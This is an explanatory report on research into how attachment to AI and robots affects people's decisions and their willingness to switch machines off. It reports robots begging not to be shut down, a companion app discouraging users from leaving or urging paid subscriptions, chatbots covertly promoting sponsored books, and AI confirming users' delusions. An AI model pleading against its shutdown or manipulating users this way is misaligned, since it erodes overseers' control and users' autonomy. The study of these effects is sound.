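A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small language model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that the researchers expected to make disempowerment more likely: attachment, treating the AI as an authority, dependence on it and vulnerability. The table summarises the scales most relevant here.

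| | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Potential for disempowerment** | | |
| Distorted beliefs | The AI supports doubtful beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user leaves moral judgement to it systematically |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over some important decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |
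| **Amplifying factors** | | |
| Attachment | The AI replaces other relationships | The user's sense of who they are depends on it |
| Authority projection | The user regularly puts its judgement above their own | The user explicitly submits to it |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was less common, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The value judgement and action scales come closest to measuring whether people hand over decisions, because someone can believe something false and still decide for themselves.

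Milder cases were much more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

In some of the conversations, people asked the AI for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It gave them exact wording and emojis and told them how long to wait before replying, and they seemed to send the messages almost unchanged. In other conversations, people called the AI "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for basic decisions about daily routines, money or physical safety. Some of these people may have been playing a game they enjoyed. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that adults sometimes choose to give up authority in a relationship, and do not treat this as harmful in itself.

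The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as someone regretting a message the AI had written. One person who had sent an AI-written message wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of distorted action in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) and of distorted belief in about 720 (0.048%). They found no signs of distorted value judgement.

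The true rates could be higher, because someone who regrets taking the AI's advice may never go back and tell it. The figures also count conversations rather than people. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has hundreds of conversations a year, so the share of users who ever have a severe one could be well above the share of conversations that are severe.

They could also be lower, because small errors matter more when something is this rare. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, which is good agreement overall, but moderate and severe are only one level apart.

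Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of approving ratings than usual. They also became more common in the ratings data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, but different kinds of users may have started to submit ratings.

### Does attachment explain it?

Conversations with stronger signs of attachment or authority projection were more likely to show potential for disempowerment. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, stronger signs of either factor were also associated with more frequent signs of actual disempowerment, and these associations were larger than those for the other two factors. This fits the argument about ceding control, but attachment may not be the cause.

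People in a crisis may both become attached to a chatbot and ask it to make their decisions. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 conversations involve someone in crisis. Half of these people are attached to the AI, compared with 10% of everyone else. People in crisis hand over an important decision in 20% of conversations and others in 2%, whether or not they are attached. Attached people then hand over a decision in 8.4% of their conversations and unattached people in 3.0%. Attachment appears to almost triple the rate, even though it has no effect in this example.

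People may also become attached to an AI because they let it make decisions for them. A shy man, for example, may become attached to a chatbot because he has relied on it for months to decide what to write to women. Long conversations also give people more chances both to express affection and to ask the AI for decisions.

The ratings could also create part of the association, because the same model rated both attachment and disempowerment from the same text. If someone wrote "I can't decide anything without you", the model might count it towards both. Researchers could at least use interviews or questionnaires to measure attachment separately from what people ask the chatbot to do.

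Kirk's month-long randomised trial avoids most of these problems, and in it a relationship-seeking manner increased people's reliance on the AI only slightly. People can also rely on an AI without letting it decide for them. To test delegation, researchers would have to vary an AI's manner for months and then measure how often people let it make choices where they had something to lose and could have decided themselves.

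Sharma and colleagues also link their findings to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy and culture as AI takes over more of the work. They suggest that people who work with AI may first outcompete those who don't, even if the work they produce with AI no longer reflects their values. This could happen without a dramatic surrender of control or any affection for the AI.

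### Robots that plead to stay on

The most direct tests of whether pity stops people from switching off a machine used robots with prepared behaviour, years before modern chatbots existed. In Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, people spent eight minutes playing a code-breaking game with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which gave either good or poor suggestions and was either polite or pushy about them.

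The researchers told participants that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them to switch it off, the robot begged them not to. Its speech slowed as they turned the dial and sped up again if they turned it back.

All 38 people in the analysis switched it off. The table shows how long they took on average.

| | Pushy robot | Polite robot |
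|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 12 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Good suggestions | 15 seconds | 35 seconds |

People took longest with the polite robot that had helped them most, but they still obeyed. The averages each come from only 8 or 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues advise interpreting them with great care. None of the 38 people refused, which is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 9%. Because the robot begged in every group, the experiment cannot show what difference begging made.

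*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) compared a robot that objected to being switched off with one that stayed silent. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that saving the data would take some time and that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot cried out that it was scared and asked them not to.

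Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on (30%, 95% interval roughly 19% to 45%). Only 1 of the 42 people with a silent robot did so. Participants were randomly assigned, so the plea almost certainly caused the difference. Among people who switched the robot off, those who heard the plea took 10 seconds on average, and those with a silent robot took 5 seconds.

The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a free choice, two were curious whether it would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by its behaviour. One man wrote that a good person would not want to make anyone or anything feel fear.

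Liking seems to have mattered less than the plea. The robot joked and talked about its birthday with some participants and stuck to the task with others. People liked the joking robot more, and those who liked the robot more tended to feel more stressed afterwards. People who met the joking robot were not significantly more likely to leave it on, but only 14 people in the whole experiment left the robot on, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Among people who heard the plea and switched the robot off, those who had met the businesslike version hesitated for an average of 14 seconds, compared with 6 for those who had met the joking one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the businesslike robot's sudden show of emotion confused people, in which case some of the hesitation came from surprise rather than affection.

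The two experiments suggest that people are much less likely to give in to a machine's appeals when someone has told them to switch it off. Other studies fit this explanation. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which a robot received the electric shocks. Participants felt compassion for the robot, but all of them followed instructions up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40% in the corresponding experiment with a human victim. In another study, everyone told to destroy a small robot with a hammer did so.

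But nobody randomly assigned people to the 2007 or the 2018 experiment, and the two used different robots and pleas. The contrast between an instruction and a choice is also less clear than it looks, because Horstmann's participants gave the experimenter's sentence an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice). Many of them seem to have heard it as a request.

Leaving Nao on also required no sacrifice and put nobody at risk. A student who spares a seemingly frightened robot while a computer saves some data has made a harmless, kind choice, even if she knows the robot probably feels nothing. The 30% result therefore supports the premise that pity can affect what people do, but not that it would do so if the decision required a sacrifice or put someone at risk.

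### Later tests

*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) examines a conflict closer to Nadia's, in which a robot asks for one thing and a human in charge asks for another. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) reports that people with a more positive attitude to robots were more likely to grant the robot's request to stay on rather than turn it off. People already had these attitudes, so the correlation does not show that making someone fond of a robot would change their decision.

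Oberlender and Erel had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch with interest, then asked them to switch the arm off. For half the students, the motors all cut out at once, as they normally would, and most described this in negative terms, as if the robot had died. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the power went off, and most said it had gone to sleep. This second group also rated the robot as more likeable and more intelligent than the first group did. A designer can therefore change how switching a machine off feels without giving it a face or a voice. The study compared only two ways of shutting down, so we can't tell from it whether either would make people refuse.

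Comparable experiments in which people have to shut down a modern conversational AI are hard to find. The closest equivalent is probably the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues in which a companion app tried to stop users from leaving. Participants learned that their required time was over and had to send one of three ready-made farewells before the companion replied. They had not decided for themselves to leave, which may have made it easier to keep them talking. Ending a chat is also a much smaller step than switching a system off, because the user can return to the companion later.

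In informal role-plays, some people acting as an AI's guard have reportedly agreed to release it, but a few games between volunteers cannot show how often a real guard would.

The closest thing to a real test may be the return of GPT-4o after its users complained. They could not keep the model running themselves, but their complaints led OpenAI to do so. People can therefore influence a decision to switch a system off even when they don't control it. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to please its customers, and bringing the product back did not give it authority over anything.

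## What makes people less susceptible?

Nadia, who supervises the water company's AI system, could guard against her fondness for it by waiting a day before deciding about the update, trying to think about the system differently, taking a course on manipulation, or letting her manager decide. People have suggested all these remedies for dealing with salespeople, swindlers or chatbots. Researchers have tested some of them, but mostly on people who had no bond with whoever was trying to influence them.

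### Waiting until calm

Strong arousal usually fades within hours, so it should have less influence on a decision made the next day. This is one reason many countries give buyers a cooling-off period of a few days in which they can cancel certain contracts. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces these laws to a British act of 1964. In the United States, people generally have three days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door seller. Supporters of the rule argued that people at home can't walk away from a seller as they could in a shop, and may buy something just to make the seller leave.

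Few buyers use a cooling-off period to cancel a purchase. Sovern surveyed American businesses that had to offer one. Of those that gave customers only a written notice of the right to cancel, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also told customers about it orally. Telling customers may therefore make them more likely to cancel, but the sellers chose whether to do so, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

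A cooling-off law can be useful even if few buyers cancel. In Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern says sellers may offer better deals because they know buyers can back out. However, Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that people in his Australian research stuck with their choice even when the alternative seemed better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask if they still wanted to opt in. A rule that cancels the sale unless the buyer confirms it might therefore protect more people than a right to cancel, which doesn't help buyers who forget they have it.

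Bargaining experiments test the effect of waiting more directly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, partly out of anger. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that people accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but 60% to 80% when they had to wait about ten minutes.

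Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran an online version with 1,250 people and let the second player reconsider after 24 hours. When players divided lottery tickets for prizes of €500, the share who rejected an offer of two tickets out of ten fell from 28% to 21%. When they divided €10 in cash, it barely changed (43% to 39%). The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without a delay, so some people may have changed their answer simply because the researchers asked again.

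In these games, waiting made people concede more. Conceding is sensible if the only alternative is to get nothing, but anger can also stop someone from accepting a bad deal. Waiting helps only with feelings that fade. A woman who is in love with a romance swindler will still be in love with him three days later, and he will probably have kept messaging her during that time.

### Rethinking or naming the emotion

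People can also change the feeling itself by thinking about the situation differently, which psychologists call reappraisal. A nervous speaker might tell herself that the audience wants her to do well. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Thomas Webb, Eleanor Miles and Paschal Sheeran found that reappraisal changed emotional responses by about 0.36 standard deviations on average.

Reappraisal can also affect decisions. In 2009 Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues asked people to approach a series of gambles as a professional trader would, treating each as one of many. This made them less averse to losses, and their hands sweated less when they lost. In 2010 Mascha van 't Wout and colleagues found that people who reappraised unfair offers in the ultimatum game accepted more of them, so here, as with waiting, calmer people were easier to take advantage of.

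Naming an emotion may also weaken it. In 2012 Katharina Kircanski, who later led the fraud experiment, and her colleagues tested this on people afraid of spiders. Some participants described their fear aloud while facing a tarantula, and others used different methods. When they faced a tarantula again a week later, those who had named their fear sweated less than the others but reported just as much fear. The researchers didn't test whether naming excitement would help someone turn down a swindler.

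It can also help to know where a feeling came from. In experiments published in 2013, Jeremy Yip and Stéphane Côté found that anxiety unrelated to the decision made people avoid risks mainly if they were poor at identifying the causes of their emotions. Telling people the source of their anxiety removed this difference. But this works by showing people that a feeling is irrelevant. Nadia already knows she is fond of the system because she enjoys talking to it, and knowing that does not give her the same reason to ignore the feeling.

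### Training people to spot scams

Training teaches people to recognise scams rather than manage their emotions. In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) tested this kind of training at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) with 106 younger and 108 older adults. Participants judged 24 emails, half of them scams, then did one of three activities and judged 24 more. One group read about common signs of a scam, such as misspellings and false urgency. Another read the same list and then practised finding the signs in three emails. The third group got no training.

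| | Scams judged correctly, before and after | Genuine emails judged correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and practice | 70% → 81% | 59% → 46% |
| Reading only | 74% → 80% | 60% → 54% |
| No training | 70% → 67% | 65% → 63% |

People who practised became more suspicious of emails but no better at telling scams from genuine ones. They caught more scams but also mistook more genuine emails for scams. Out of 24 emails, they got about 15.5 right before the training and 15.2 after it.

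Alberts and colleagues separated these two things using signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell scams from genuine emails as *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*). *H* is the share of scams that people call scams, *F* is the share of genuine emails that they call scams, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the group that practised, the averages give a *d′* of 0.52 + 0.23 = 0.75 before training and 0.88 − 0.10 = 0.78 afterwards, which is almost the same. Yet both trained groups became more confident in their answers.

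Suspicion does more harm when scams are rare. Suppose 5 of the 100 emails in someone's inbox are scams. At the rates in the table, practice would help her catch about half a scam more but also lead her to reject about 12 more genuine emails. That may still be worthwhile if a single scam could take her savings and most of the genuine emails are advertisements, but not if one of them is a real warning from her bank. People probably judge their own email differently from a researcher's examples, and nobody in the experiment could lose money.

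In 2014, Susanne Scheibe and colleagues telephoned people who had already been victims of fraud and warned them about a particular scam. Two or four weeks later, a former telemarketer called and tried to sell them a fake scheme. Fewer people accepted it outright after a warning, even if the warning had been about a different scam. A warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals, but it lost some of its effect between the second and fourth weeks.

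### Revealing a motive

Warnings can also come from the person giving the advice. Many professionals must tell clients if they stand to gain from a recommendation, so that clients can take that into account. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that such disclosures can make people more likely to follow bad advice.

One study paired strangers as advisers and choosers. The chooser picked one of two lotteries with small prizes, such as gift cards and chocolate, and could see that one had better prizes. The adviser got a reward only if the chooser picked the worse one. In some pairs, the adviser had to disclose this incentive in writing.

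| How the chooser learned of the motive | Where the chooser decided | Chose the worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Did not learn of it | In front of the adviser | 42% |
| From the adviser | In front of the adviser | 76% |
| **Fourth experiment** | | |
| From the adviser | In front of the adviser | 77% |
| From the researchers, and the adviser knew | In front of the adviser | 60% |
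| From the researchers, and the adviser did not know | In front of the adviser | 43% |
| **Fifth experiment** | | |
| From the adviser | In front of the adviser | 71% |
| From the adviser | Same people, choosing again in private | 41% |
| From the adviser | In private from the start | 42% |

Choosers trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but felt more pressure to follow it. "I get a prize if you choose this" sounds like a request for a favour, which is awkward to refuse face to face. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), also by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, describes a related worry that turning down the advice will look like an accusation of dishonesty.

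The fifth experiment also shows that a cooling-off period can work even for people who are not emotionally aroused. Among choosers whose adviser had disclosed the motive and recommended the worse lottery, 88% picked it in front of the adviser, but only 50% stuck with it once the adviser had left and they had privacy, rather than more time. These were real choices, but each group was small, and the prizes were modest even in a second experiment that offered vouchers of up to $50.

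An AI companion can put users in a similar position by saying that it will lose its memory unless they pay for a subscription. This reveals a commercial motive and asks for a favour at the same time. A user who closes the app before deciding at least has the privacy that helped the people making choices in Sah's research.

### Labelling sponsored recommendations

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, April 2026) reports a test of a more familiar kind of disclosure. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading AI models. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books should have been about as good as the rest.

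| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a briefing and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

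The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower when they saw the labels and were briefed that the chatbot would promote some books, but the difference was not statistically significant (adjusted p = .47). The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from about 12.5 points lower to 1 point higher, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The labels may therefore have had a modest effect, but the share clearly stayed well above the 27% who chose a sponsored book when the chatbot only listed those books first. Salvi and colleagues also ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, which makes the comparison less reliable.

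Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. When the researchers told them which books the chatbot had been promoting and let them choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, whether or not they had seen the labels. They could not swap it for another book, so we can't tell from this how many would have preferred one that the chatbot had talked down.

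### Why knowing is not enough

The chatbots' tactics may partly explain why the labels did so little. The models wrote at length about sponsored books but only briefly, and often with doubts, about the others. If a chatbot says a rival novel is slow, the word "Sponsored" doesn't help a reader judge whether that is true. She would need information that the chatbot left out.

Even someone who recognises an influence has to guess how far to correct for it. If a friend recommends his sister's restaurant, we know he is biased, but the food may still be excellent. People may also see no need to correct. Sah and colleagues cite research in which patients accepted that gifts could influence doctors in general, but few thought their own doctor was affected. Salvi's participants had little reason to resist, since they were getting a free book and the sponsored books were no worse than the others.

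*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2017) found a similar result for default options, which apply unless a person chooses something else. People filled in a hypothetical document about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. The default affected their answers even when the researchers told them about it, and even when they could revise their answers afterwards.

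### Saying that it is an AI

Telling people they are dealing with an AI has had mixed results. Students felt less close to a conversation partner labelled as an AI, but this does not necessarily make people harder to persuade. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Labelling the messages as AI-written did not make them significantly less persuasive, although most people believed the label.

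In a field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, published in 2019, a voice chatbot telephoned customers of a Chinese finance company and offered to renew their loans. Purchases were about 80% lower when it said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot. The study measured real purchases, but customers could hang up, whereas Gallegos's participants had agreed to read a message. People have also become far more used to talking with AI since 2019. The chatbot offered the same loan whether or not it disclosed what it was, so some customers may have turned down a loan that would have suited them.

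### Asking a second person

Requiring another person's approval could help because that person may not share the first one's feelings. Nadia's manager may never have talked to the system, so he would have no fondness for it. A 2012 review by Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter gives some indirect support for this idea. They found that groups generally make more self-interested decisions than individuals and, for example, trust strangers with less money. But the groups made decisions together, rather than one person approving another's decision.

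A second person may be less useful if both people rely on the same machine. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had people work alone or in pairs on a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction and to miss a problem that the aid failed to report.

The protection therefore depends on how independent the second person is. If two people each have a 10% chance of giving in, and decide independently, both will give in 1% of the time. If the second instead approves 80% of what the first approves, both will give in 8% of the time. Nadia's manager would be a better safeguard if he read the engineers' report on the update himself instead of asking her, or the system, to summarise it.

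### People who are already attached

Most of these experiments involved strangers, or a chatbot that participants had just met. Scheibe's volunteers had lost money to fraud, but they did not know the caller. We therefore can't assume the same remedies would help someone who has talked to an AI companion every night for a year.

In 2016, Sandra Langeslag and Jan van Strien tested reappraisal on people who were in a relationship or had recently ended one. Participants looked at pictures of their partner or former partner, and reported weaker infatuation and attachment after thinking about the person's faults or what was wrong with the relationship. They gave these ratings straight after the exercise, so the results don't show whether the effect lasted. The researchers also did not test whether reappraisal made people less willing to do what a partner asked.

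Other remedies are so far mainly recommendations. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, describes a course that lets students experience an AI's mistakes and flattery. He bases it on inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to a weak form of persuasion helps people resist stronger forms. Experiments support the theory for other kinds of persuasion, but he describes its use against AI's influence as untested. He also acknowledges that his course deals more with how people misuse AI than with how they relate to it emotionally.

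Since November 2025, New York has required companion apps to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. A reminder could help someone who has become confused about what the companion is. But most users already know it isn't human, and those who are attached became attached despite knowing this.
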